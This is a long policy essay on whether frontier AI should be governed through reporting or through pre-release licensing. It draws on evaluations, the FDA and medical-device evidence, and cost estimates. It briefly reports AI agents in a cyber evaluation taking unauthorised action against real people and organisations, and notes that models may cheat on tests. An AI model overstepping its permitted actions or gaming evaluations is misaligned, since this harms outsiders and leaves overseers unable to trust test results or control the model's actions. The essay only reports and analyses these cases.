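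Evaluators know even less about whether safeguards work. In February 2026, AISI published an automated method that finds ways around the best-defended systems. In October, it reported that removing hazardous data from the training of open-weight protein models worked, but that later fine-tuning might undo the benefit. The tests can also be dangerous. During a routine AISI cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A law that made every developer run such tests would need to specify how to contain them.

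The second premise is therefore partly out of date, because evaluators can now show convincingly that a model has certain dangerous abilities, at least in hacking. They are much worse at showing that a model lacks an ability or that its safeguards will hold, since a low score may mean only that the test was too short or the model cheated. Evidence of a dangerous ability is enough for a rule that restricts models after a bad result, but a licence that requires the developer to prove its model safe needs evidence that the ability is absent or the safeguards will hold. The immaturity of evaluations is now a better argument against that sort of licence than against all standards.

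### Weak tests also make weak reports

A test that is too unreliable to use in a rule is just as unreliable in a report. An official who reads that a model failed to break into a network may be falsely reassured, and the registry contains no better evidence. Its figures on computation and training data don't depend on evaluations, but they are only a crude guide to what a model can do.

The usual reply is that mistakes do less harm in a report than in a legal limit. Suppose a law banned the release of models with a time horizon above 24 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so nobody could say whether releasing it was legal. A report could include the interval, and an official could ask for more tests or compare the result with other filings. The reply is sound as long as the report describes the method as well as the score. For Zero Energy, that would mean disclosing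 the disabled safeguards, the missing defenders, the setup error and the amount of computation allowed.

Reporting also depends on a reader who can interpret what companies submit. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), specialist evaluators with unusual access to the company's internal data examined how much AI was speeding up its research. They found that much of the important evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither they nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it. Anthropic also had most of the evidence that METR found most informative removed from the public version, to avoid helping competitors. A confidential registry could give the government that evidence, which is an advantage over voluntary publication. But an ordinary government office would find it at least as hard to interpret as METR did.

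Weak tests therefore do less harm under reporting than under a rule, but reporting still needs good ones. A government that chose reporting because the tests were poor would have to spend money improving them, or its registry would fill with results that nobody could use.

### Waiting may take too long

The other objection is that standards may mature only after the harm has happened. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Less than eight months later, AISI announced that models had beaten a much better defended network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to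 4.7 months.

An agency might take two years to set up, which is consistent with Stanford HAI's "months, if not years". If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold before the agency opened. A government that waits for clear evidence of need before setting up an agency will be late by however long that takes. This is a weakness in the fifth premise even if the other four are true, and it matters most for irreversible harm.

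Tests for AI models may also stay immature. In most industries, engineers refine their tests while the product changes slowly. AISI, by contrast, spent five months on a range that lasted for one round of testing. If new models keep outpacing new tests, the immaturity argument will be as strong in 2030 as it was in 2024, and it would justify waiting indefinitely.

Guha and colleagues offer a precedent against early licensing. In 2010, scientists announced a synthetic life form, and commentators warned that amateurs would soon be making new pathogens at home. Congress held a hearing, but the predicted disasters didn't happen, and most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. A strict licensing law passed that year would have addressed a danger that didn't exist. But this is a single case picked with hindsight, and in synthetic biology no government laboratory was reporting that the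 predicted ability had arrived.

### When should the reporting-only stage end?

McKernon and colleagues would add rules "only if and when empirical evidence demonstrates a clear need". This doesn't settle what would count as evidence, who would decide or by when. Singer and colleagues list work for California to do next, including better evaluation, fuller incident reports to the government and a response to AI that automates its own research, but the list sets no point at which stricter rules should follow. Schuett and colleagues come closer to setting one, because they state the assumptions behind their advice and say more specific rules might be better if those assumptions turned out wrong. A government could check every year whether safety practices were still new and regulators still lacked expertise, but none of these ideas is a trigger for stricter rules that a legislature could enact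 as written.

AI companies have written more precise thresholds for themselves. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one in Anthropic's safety policy. It applies when the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment, concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic first said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November said that it had, based on the progress it expected. OpenAI has a "Critical" level for hacking ability, and AISI's December results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached it.

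These examples show that a trigger can be measurable and that an outsider can check it. But the companies chose the thresholds and decide what happens when a model crosses them. A reporting law could require developers to tell the government at that point and hand over the evidence, and could name the official who must respond.

A legislature drafting its own trigger would want to know whether rules are needed and whether anyone could write good ones. Serious incidents would show a need, as would an independent test in which a model did something dangerous with its safeguards on. The clearest evidence of need would be a developer reporting a danger and releasing the model anyway, as in the March example. Detecting this would not require better tests. Evidence that good rules were possible would include separate evaluators getting the same results from the same model, and safeguards still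 working months after passing a test.

The immaturity argument holds only if someone will know how to write rules by the time they are needed. In computer security, rules may be needed before anyone knows how to write them. AISI can show that models break into well-defended networks, but nobody can yet certify that the safeguards on those models will hold. A legislature that waits for both kinds of evidence could wait a long time, so it might do better to set a deadline for either adding rules or explaining why not. Even with annual reviews, the length of task that models can complete would grow tenfold between reviews at METR's current doubling time.

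## What is the case for requiring approval before release?

Supporters of licensing can agree with McKernon and colleagues that safety tests are immature and still draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if nobody can tell whether a powerful model is safe, its developer should have to delay release until somebody can. Waiting matters most when a mistake could not be undone.

### Harms that nobody can undo

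A trained model's parameters, or weights, can fit in a single computer file. Anderljung and colleagues point out that running a trained model costs far less than making one, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build it. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its language model LLaMA. Within a week, people had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms.

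Anderljung and colleagues would hold back only models that might be dangerous, until the developer can show that deployment is safe. Security researchers similarly keep a software flaw secret until the company has had time to fix it. Anderljung and colleagues don't oppose open-weight models in general, and they think publishing weights lowers costs and helps academics hold developers to account.

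A model can be stolen before its developer has decided whether to release it, and the developer can't then recall it. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for an American approval system, cites research by the think tank RAND, which found that developers' security was inadequate and that even heavy spending might not keep out the best-resourced states. Models have since broken into simulated networks in AISI's tests, but nobody was defending those networks, so the tests don't show that a model could steal weights from a well-guarded developer.

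Use inside the company can also have lasting effects. Anderljung and colleagues note that a developer might never release a model but still distribute intellectual property created with it. If an unsafe model had written software for millions of customers, switching the model off would not remove the software.

However, refusing a licence may only delay the danger. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues estimated that other developers commonly matched or beat a new result within one or two years. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind had apparently built a better model, Gopher, within seven months. A delay that long is useful if people use it to prepare, for example by getting DNA manufacturers to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

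Publishing a model's weights can't be undone. That is a reason to act before release, but it doesn't show that a government needs licences, because a mandatory standard could also forbid developers from publishing dangerous weights. Under a standard, however, the developer would judge its own compliance, and if it judged badly, the regulator might find out only after other people had copied the weights.

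### Who pays for a disaster

A developer collects much of the reward from a successful model, while the harm from a catastrophic one would fall on people everywhere. Salvador calls this a market failure. Suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $20 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion, twice the profit. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion and it profits from the release. A larger fine for causing a disaster wouldn't change this, because the company couldn't pay it. Requiring approval avoids the problem by allowing a regulator to block the release before it does any damage.

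The example assumes that companies care only about money, which is unfair to some developers. But a careful developer may lose customers to a faster one. Salvador cites a 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI had pressured its safety team to rush its tests to meet a launch date.

### Evidence that developers would not otherwise gather

In 1937, the American company S.E. Massengill shipped 633 crates of a new liquid medicine, mainly for children with strep throat. The company had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested it for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, as Salvador recounts. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to refuse a drug, so the law resembled a notification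 requirement with a waiting period.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) analyse how the modern version of this system works and whether it would suit AI. They define approval regulation as requiring a firm to test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, with a regulator using the results to decide whether the firm can take that step.

Without a regulator's veto, a firm tests until it is satisfied that launching the product makes business sense. A regulator with a veto probably wants stronger evidence, so the firm runs more experiments and follows the regulator's methods more closely. Most of the cost of approval comes from these experiments rather than from the decision itself.

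Drug companies also have a continuing reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. New drugs earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company depends on future approvals. AI developers also depend on releasing new models, so a similar incentive would probably apply to them.

Drug companies' record after approval suggests how much the FDA's veto matters. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The makers had committed to 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. Studies after approval may be slower or harder to run than the trials before it, so the comparison isn't clean. But companies had much less reason to hurry once the drugs were on sale.

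Licensing would also deal with developers that skip a test and so have nothing to report to a registry. The regulator could refuse to approve a model's release because the test is missing.

Approval may also give the public more confidence in a product. Patients can't run their own trials, but they can learn that a drug has passed the trials the regulator requires, and its label includes information from them. Carpenter and Ezell say little about how this would work for AI. Salvador expects approval to give consumers information about models that developers don't currently share. That would help buyers only if the tests were good, since a licence based on weak tests could make people trust a dangerous model.

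### Licences to deploy and licences to develop

Anderljung and colleagues discuss a licence for deploying models. To get and keep it, a developer would have to assess the model's dangerous capabilities and how reliably people can control it, let outside experts examine it, and keep monitoring it after release. The assessed risk would determine how the developer could release the model. The table gives their example of such a scheme.

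| Assessed risk | What the developer may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **No severe risk** | Release without extra restrictions | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions |
| **None found, but considerable uncertainty** | Release with close monitoring, and keep the weights from high-risk parties | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights |
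| **Some severe risks, some safe uses** | Release with tested safeguards, such as identity checks on customers | An assistant that helps develop vaccines but could also predict pathogens that evade them |
| **Severe risks that safeguards can't reliably contain** | Withhold the model, protect it from theft and consider deleting it | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture |

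On 10 March, the model in the running example would fall into the last row. It could move up a row once its safeguards worked.

A deployment licence doesn't address internal use or theft before release, and Anderljung and colleagues give both as reasons for adding a licence to develop. That licence could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. The regulator would also learn about new models earlier, which would help it keep the rules up to date.

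Supporters of development licences cite the American programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins as one precedent. Most people who possess, use or transfer these must register with the government, follow handling rules, assess their security and accept inspections. These duties apply even if nobody intends to sell anything, because a pathogen is dangerous as soon as a laboratory has it. Supporters think the same is true of some models.

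The regulator could license the company or each of its activities. A company licence would let a developer update its models quickly, while a licence for each model would give officials another chance to find problems.

Anderljung and colleagues also warned in 2023 that licensing the models of the time could impose excessive burdens, that premature rules might become entrenched, and that a regulator without enough expertise could fall under the industry's influence. They suggested subsidies for smaller companies because licensing could also strengthen the largest ones. The paper's contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which might benefit from that effect. Hadfield, who proposed the registry without licences, was also a contributor, though according to the paper, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

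### An approval process from planning to release

Salvador works out what full licensing might involve. His process adapts the certification of new aircraft designs and has an imaginary Federal AI Administration as the regulator. It has five phases:

1. **Planning.** The developer discusses its ideas with the regulator and reports how much computation it intends to use. Projects below 10^26 operations normally leave the process here, with exceptions for unusual designs.
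2. **Before training.** A board of officials and independent experts considers an application to train the model. The developer describes the design, data, schedule, safety measures and security of its data centres. It also predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training, with margins of error.
3. **Training.** The developer tests intermediate versions of the model. If the results fall outside the margins, it must revise its predictions and may have to improve its security. The board can pause training if the model is advancing much faster than expected. Meanwhile, the two sides draw up a list of requirements for release, called the certification basis, and a plan of experiments to show that the model meets each one.
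4. **Showing compliance.** The developer runs the experiments and explains how the results meet the requirements. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the developer which ones. If it is satisfied, it issues a document stating how the developer may deploy the model. Any other deployment is illegal.
5. **After release.** The developer and regulator keep testing the model with new techniques. The developer reports incidents and accepts inspections, and the regulator can fine it or suspend or revoke its certificate.

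The design gives developers a reason to predict their models' capabilities accurately and to share what they know. A developer that overestimates capabilities has to pay for protection it doesn't need, while one that underestimates them risks a pause in training.

Under this process, the developer in the example would have dealt with the regulator for months before finishing its model on 1 March. It would probably have made its 10 March discovery during an agreed experiment. It would then have had to fix the safeguards, change the model or propose a narrower use, and could not have released the model on 1 April without the regulator's agreement.

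The hard part is writing the certification basis. Aircraft rules, for example, require emergency lights to work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing, which engineers can test directly. Salvador wants AI requirements to be equally specific and testable, but also comprehensive enough that a model meeting all of them is ready for release. He doesn't supply a list, and notes that a sufficient one would probably be longer than his report. Early versions might have to rely on broad principles, which would leave more to the board's judgement.

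Salvador supports the comparison with aviation by noting that American commercial airlines had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. But that figure excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, which killed 346 people in an aircraft the Federal Aviation Administration had certified. A collision over Washington in January 2025 killed another 67. Flying is still very safe, but the 737 MAX shows that a regulator can approve a dangerous design even in an industry with decades of experience and precise tests.

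### Approval in American law

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* (S.2938) in September 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market. Legisletter's *S. 2938* explains that the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up the programme, and that developers that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* adds that the department could demand code, weights and training data. BillTrack50 reports that the tests would cover autonomous behaviour and the risk of AI approaching superintelligence, and that the programme would end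 after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill would force developers to supply evidence, but that does not make it a licensing scheme. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight of developers or their systems, and no new funding. The department would instead recommend a form of federal oversight to Congress each year. The *Review* still calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" and predicts that it will lead to active regulation. In the example, even if the department confirmed the finding of 10 March, the developer could still release the model. But if developers had to wait for the tests to finish, a slow department could delay a release much as a licensing agency can. The bill had not become law by February 2026.

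Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that a true licensing regime would need a clear statute. The Supreme Court now expects explicit authority from Congress when an agency regulates matters of major economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher doubt that the Defense Production Act, which Biden used for reporting, would be enough. Licensing also raises free-speech questions that the Court has not answered. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write to train models and the text people produce with them, but not the weights, which instruct a machine and communicate nothing to a reader. If a court treated release as speech, a licence would be a prior restraint, a restriction that applies before anyone speaks. They expect the licence to survive if it has clear criteria, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and if the government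 must justify a refusal. Placing the burden of proof on the government rather than the developer would make the licence more like a waiting period. These safeguards might be unnecessary if a court found the rules neutral about what a model says. Even with a statute, the usual reviews and public comments could take seven months to a year for each major rule, unless Congress shortened them.

### Why AI fits the medical model badly

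The FDA's system depends on conditions that Carpenter and Ezell think AI largely lacks. The regulator must know what the product is and who makes it, have tests that measure its risks, and be able to see whether firms run those tests. It must also be able to catch firms that avoid the system.

A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but an AI model can gain untested abilities through fine-tuning or new tools. If every change needs approval, the regulator will have more applications than it can handle, but if few do, a licence may cover products that nobody has examined. The companies making these changes may also know too little about the original model to test it properly.

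The same problem makes it harder to learn from experience. Doctors can combine reports from thousands of patients because the patients all took the same drug, but an incident involving one modified model may provide little evidence about another. Unreleased models are also worth stealing, so they can be dangerous even before release, while a failed drug poses little danger if it stays in the laboratory.

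Medical regulators usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. There is no comparable sample of AI catastrophes. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish risks that people can list but can't assign probabilities to, known as Knightian uncertainty, from dangers nobody has thought of yet. Tests can miss the second kind entirely. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

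The harm from a drug falls mostly on the people who take it, but an AI model could harm people who never used it, including people in other countries. National licensing would not protect a country from a dangerous model built elsewhere, and strict rules might drive developers abroad. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that international agreement matters more for AI than for medicine. They find it encouraging that European drug regulation, once looser than America's, became stricter over time.

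Some obstacles to enforcement may be manageable. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that cloud providers or regulators may be able to detect it, and the cost may keep the number of developers small. Cheaper training would weaken both advantages. Regulators would also need many more people who understand the industry. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and no similar workforce exists for AI.

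Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet. The biggest obstacles they see are the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and restrictions and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They don't think these obstacles are necessarily permanent, but they also don't claim that AI regulation should eventually require approval. American drug regulation began in 1906 without a veto over most drugs and developed over decades alongside better trials and statistics. Reporting rules and incident databases could help AI regulators learn in the same way, although Carpenter and Ezell note that registration and reporting face several of the same problems as approval.

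A serious weakness of this gradual approach, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that the worst AI disasters may be hard to recover from. Drug law advanced partly because Congress could respond to the deaths of 1937 with a better statute, and Mark and Scher note that the Federal Aviation Administration grew out of a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. Supporters of early licensing fear that an AI disaster would leave no chance to improve the law afterward. Carpenter and Ezell accept that catastrophic risks may call for stricter regulation from the start, but an early regulator would still lack the indicators it needed to decide which models to approve.

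## How much more does approval cost than reporting?

A rule that holds back a dangerous model also holds back harmless ones, which hurts their developers and customers. Under an approval regime, a developer has to prepare an application, wait for a decision and plan without knowing the outcome. Some companies will decide that a project isn't worth the trouble and never start it. A company can measure the burden of the application and the wait, and guess at the effect of the uncertainty, but nobody keeps a record of the projects that companies never started.

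| Cost | Under reporting | Under approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparing the file** | Staff time to describe the model and any tests already run | The same, plus whatever tests the regulator demands |
| **Waiting** | None, if filing is enough | Until the regulator decides |
| **Uncertainty about the verdict** | No verdict, though officials may ask questions | The regulator may refuse, set conditions or want more evidence |
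| **Projects never started** | Probably few | Possibly many |

Suppose the tests on 10 March had found nothing alarming. Under reporting, the developer would fill in the form and release its model on 1 April, but under approval it would lose sales for every week the decision came after that date, even though the model was safe.

### What reporting costs

The Commerce Department estimated that its proposed reporting rule, since abandoned, would require 5,000 hours of paperwork a year from all new respondents combined (Federal Register, 2024). It judged that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If 15 companies filed, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two months of one employee's time. At $200 an hour, the whole industry would pay $1 million a year.

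Frontier developers would hardly notice this cost. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), or about $1 million every eight minutes.

The estimate may well be too low. The department was assessing its own proposal, and nobody could check the figure against experience. Officials could also have asked about any safety or security matter. Companies would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete response and seven days to clarify an answer. Deadlines like these can pull senior engineers away from other work at a bad moment, which costs more than their hourly pay. The estimate also leaves out the damage to a company if its filings leaked. But even if the estimate was 100 times too low, the industry's annual cost would equal about 13 hours of Anthropic's spending.

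The official figures for SB 53 cover the state's costs but not the companies'. California's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). That estimate is only a rough guide because it included reviewing incident reports, a task the amended bill gave to another state office. The bill's sponsors called its demands on large developers "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". They had an interest in saying so, but a company that already writes a safety framework can comply with much of the law by publishing and following it.

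A proposed California ballot initiative would demand more than SB 53, creating a commission to certify frontier AI companies every year and, in limited circumstances, delay expansions of their models' capabilities. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that the initiative would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, at least five to ten times what the Department of Justice expected to spend on SB 53. Approval accounts for only part of the difference, because the commission would also conduct audits, certify outside evaluators and review companies' plans for displaced workers. Companies would cover most of the cost through fees, including an annual charge of up to 0.5% of their revenue in California. A developer earning $1 billion in the state could pay $5 million a year in addition to its own compliance costs.

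### The price of waiting

The best figures on what approval costs a company come from medical devices. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of most Class I devices only have to register their facilities. Class II devices usually go through a lighter review, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Class III devices generally need full approval based on clinical evidence.

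*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites average costs of $24 million for the lighter review and $75 million for full approval, and an average delay of ten months for the lighter review. The figures come from a survey in which 204 mostly young companies reported their own costs. Companies that dislike a regulation have some reason to report high costs.

A $75 million expense can determine whether a product is worth making for a small device company, but Anthropic spends that much in less than ten hours. Waiting for approval would cost a frontier developer far more. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $185 million a day. If a new model would raise that by 10%, a 30-day delay would postpone about $550 million in sales, which is several hundred times the estimated cost of a year's reporting for the whole industry. The 10% is an assumption, and the company would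 lose less than the missing revenue because it wouldn't have to pay to serve those customers. It would also lose fewer customers if its competitors had to wait too.

### First entrants and slow reviews

Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compares review times for the first device of each new kind with those for the devices that followed it. A conference version describes the data as American device approvals from 1977 to 2007. The first devices spent 34% longer in review, a difference of 7.2 months. This implies that they took about 28 months and later ones about 21.

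The extra delay cost about $6.7 million on top of the average $94 million needed to bring a high-risk device to market, according to Fierce Biotech's *Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage due to FDA regs*. Private companies with revenue below $500 million made 14% of the later devices but only 7% of the first ones. This fits the idea that slow reviews discourage small companies from going first, although they may have had other reasons to follow. Stern's data cover devices that won approval, so we can't tell from them how many companies gave up before applying.

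Stern found that approval times for medical devices had little to do with technological novelty and fell substantially once the FDA published objective guidelines. Much of the delay in approving a new kind of device therefore seems to come from uncertainty about what an application should contain, which a regulator can reduce without lowering its standards. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a review of European rules for medical software, uses Stern's distinction between this uncertainty and uncertainty about how the product works. It finds that lack of knowledge can keep companies, especially start-ups, out of the market.

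Frontier AI has both problems. Salvador's process depends on testable requirements, and until someone writes them, developers would have to apply for approval without knowing what they had to prove.

Evidence from drugs is less discouraging. Economists have debated since at least 1973 whether strict review discourages drug innovation, but Stern notes that earlier studies found a regulatory advantage for companies that moved early. So approval doesn't always put early movers at a disadvantage, and the findings for devices may not apply to AI either.

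A review's length and predictability may matter more than whether there is one. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* describes research by Smyth, McDonald and Falck-Zepeda on genetically modified crops. They concluded that businesses suspend investment when decisions take longer than six years, but that timely, consistent regulators don't create undue uncertainty. For novel foods, an approval process of 12 to 18 months still left an average return of 21.3%, within the 15% to 25% that companies typically aim for.

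### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

Rogers comes closer to measuring the fourth cost, the projects that companies never start. The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device into a lower class. Rogers compared those devices with similar ones that stayed in their class over the same period. The comparison is fairly convincing because companies found the moves hard to predict and patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

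The table gives the main results. Rogers studied 12 device types that moved from Class III to Class II. The price figure for the move to Class I covers only 15 types.

| Outcome | Class III to II: full approval to lighter review | Class II to I: lighter review to registration |
|---|---|---|
| **Patents** | At least doubled | Up 62%, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
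| **New companies entering** | Up 600%, from 0.1 a year | Up 72% |
| **Prices of procedures using the device** | Little change | Down 32% |
| **Serious injuries and deaths reported** | No statistically significant change | Significant fall |

The best-known case is soft contact lenses, which the FDA moved to Class II in 1994. Rogers credits the change for both a patent worth an estimated $930 million and the rise of Acuvue, now the leading brand.

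The percentages look dramatic partly because the starting numbers are small. A 600% rise from 0.1 new companies a year means a type of device went from attracting one new company a decade to attracting seven. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier version, restated the results in absolute terms. Each type of device gained about 15 patents a year, from a base of eight, and 2.3 new products a year, from a base of 0.5. He described the safety results for the move from Class III to II as mixed and somewhat noisy. The table's entry on prices after that move also comes from Fiedler.

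The second column matters more for AI policy because it shows what happened when registration replaced review before sale. Innovation rose less than it did after devices moved from Class III to II, and the evidence for the rise is weaker. If AI followed the same pattern, a government could avoid much of the harm to innovation by making approval lighter, without abolishing it. But the two groups contain different products, and simple items such as ventilator tubing may leave less room for invention.

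### Safety and the value of approval

Rogers attributes the surprising fall in injuries after the FDA dropped its review partly to lawsuits. Companies could often defend themselves in court by showing that their devices had passed FDA review, and losing that defence gave them more reason to make their devices safe. The improvement was concentrated among large companies, which fits this explanation, because a small company can go bankrupt instead of paying a huge claim.

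This supports combining reporting with liability for ordinary accidents. But even the largest AI developer could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so liability would be a poor substitute for approval in the cases that most worry supporters of licensing.

Rogers also found that when the FDA relaxed its rules early, while people were still learning how a device could fail, innovation rose but risk could rise too. For mature devices, easing the rules improved both innovation and safety. Frontier models are closer to the first group, since evaluators keep finding new abilities and new ways around safeguards. The devices in the study were established products that the FDA had judged relatively safe for their class, so the results can't show what would happen if a government dropped approval for a risky new technology. Rogers describes review before sale as compelling for high-risk, groundbreaking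 products.

Approval is also worth money to a company because it provides a legal defence. Product liability can cost American device makers up to 3.8% of revenue, and since 2008 full FDA approval has blocked many claims under state law. If an AI licence gave similar protection, a developer would recover part of what it spent on the application. Customers might also be more willing to buy if they trusted the regulator's tests. However, these benefits go to the company, and protection from lawsuits would give it less reason to do more than the regulator required.

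### Do the results apply to AI models?

The percentages from medical devices almost certainly don't carry over to AI. Clinical trials take a long time because doctors have to wait to see how the device affects the people using it. AISI needed only four days to show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into its hardest simulated network. If an AI regulator could rely on tests like that, it could decide much faster than the FDA. Evidence that safeguards will keep working would take longer to collect.

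But a delay of a given length does more damage to an AI developer. Until recently, the claim that delay reduces innovation rested largely on companies' own reports, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review of the EU's device rules. The review describes an economic model in which a longer review leaves less time to sell the product under patent protection, because patents run from the date of filing. In the model, giving the riskiest devices up to three more years of protection would raise development effort by about 13%, though this figure depends on the model's assumptions.

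A government can't extend the period in which an AI model is better than its competitors the way it can extend a patent. Stern's first entrants spent an extra 7.2 months in review. If an AI model were delayed that long, then at METR's current doubling time, the best models would be handling tasks four times as long by the time it reached the market as they were when the delay began.

Frequent updates are also harder to manage under approval than under reporting. If a developer changed its model every six weeks and each version needed a ten-month review, about seven versions would be waiting at any time. A regulator could avoid this by adapting the "families" in McKernon and colleagues' registry and requiring a new approval only when a version clearly exceeded the abilities of those already approved. Licensing the company instead of each model would also reduce delays, though either approach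 would let more unexamined changes reach the public.

### The Center for Data Innovation's objections

In May 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, responded with a general case against the idea. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro accepts that concerns about AI and computer security are legitimate, but argues that requiring approval would slow American developers, let politicians influence their products and leave foreign models unaffected.

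Castro's main evidence on delay is that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, while AI companies often develop models in months. Reviewing models that slowly would be absurd, but an aircraft is a physical machine that people must build and fly, and Castro doesn't estimate how long an AI review would take. The claim that approval would discourage experimentation is a prediction, though Rogers's results for devices make it more plausible.

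On politics, Castro notes that former national security officials must submit their books for review before publication, which has led to years of disputes over delays and restrictions. This shows that a narrow approval system can be misused or at least badly run. Castro predicts that developers would start competing for officials' favour, and argues that the government could have held up Anthropic's products during the company's dispute with the Department of War. Export controls already let the government do something similar. They kept two Anthropic models offline for 18 days in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) and Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026). A licensing law would make such interference easier unless it limited the grounds for refusal.

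The claim that approval would not improve safety has the least support. Castro expects foreign developers to keep publishing open-weight models that anyone can download, and compares the situation to attempts to restrict encryption. He may be right in the long run, but joint tests by AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. While that gap lasts, delaying the strongest American models would keep some abilities from becoming widely available and give defenders time to repair their software. Castro wants defenders to make those repairs anyway, and he is surely right that insecure software is a large part of the problem.

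Instead of requiring approval, he would give CAISI more money and rely on voluntary testing. This would avoid most of the costs described in this section, but a developer could refuse testing or release its model despite a bad result.

The same think tank had also objected to reporting earlier. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) warned that compute thresholds might miss capable models and burden open-source projects. She objected mainly to the rule's method of selecting targets, which would be just as much of a problem in a licensing law.

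### Small companies and competition

Approval tends to favour companies that have been through it before. Rogers found that after the FDA relaxed its rules, innovation increased most among smaller companies with less regulatory experience. Rogers concludes that knowledge of how to deal with the regulator stays inside companies instead of spreading through the industry. An established company can also spread the cost of its lawyers and testing staff over many products.

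Defenders of AI regulation reply that compute thresholds exempt almost everyone. The Commerce Department described all the companies its rule might cover as well-resourced, and certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses, which it defined as those with at most $47 million in revenue. SB 53's sponsors said that it "would impose no burden on smaller companies". That is nearly true, but a company below the law's revenue threshold still has to publish a limited transparency report if its model crosses the compute threshold.

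The exemption protects start-ups that build products on somebody else's model, but not a start-up that wants to compete with Anthropic or OpenAI, because it would have to train a model above the threshold. If it had raised $500 million and approval cost as much as it does for a high-risk medical device, the application would take 15% of its money. It would then have to pay its staff while it waited, possibly with nothing to sell. Anthropic could afford to wait, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. If the start-up failed, customers, including the small companies that the threshold had exempted, would have fewer suppliers and might pay more.

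For such a start-up, however, the cost of computing would be a bigger obstacle than licensing. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, and few companies could match that under any regulatory system. Licensing would probably affect competition most if a challenger had found a much cheaper way to train a frontier model. A fixed threshold might exempt that challenger at first, but it would need a license if the regulator lowered the threshold to keep up with better algorithms.

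### When reporting becomes expensive

Reporting can also become costly if many governments require it separately. Developers already face different laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. If all 50 American states adopted a reporting requirement as demanding as the Commerce Department's, and a company spent 333 hours a year on each, the total would be nearly 17,000 hours, or the work of about eight full-time employees. A large developer could easily afford this, but a new one might prefer to hire engineers instead.

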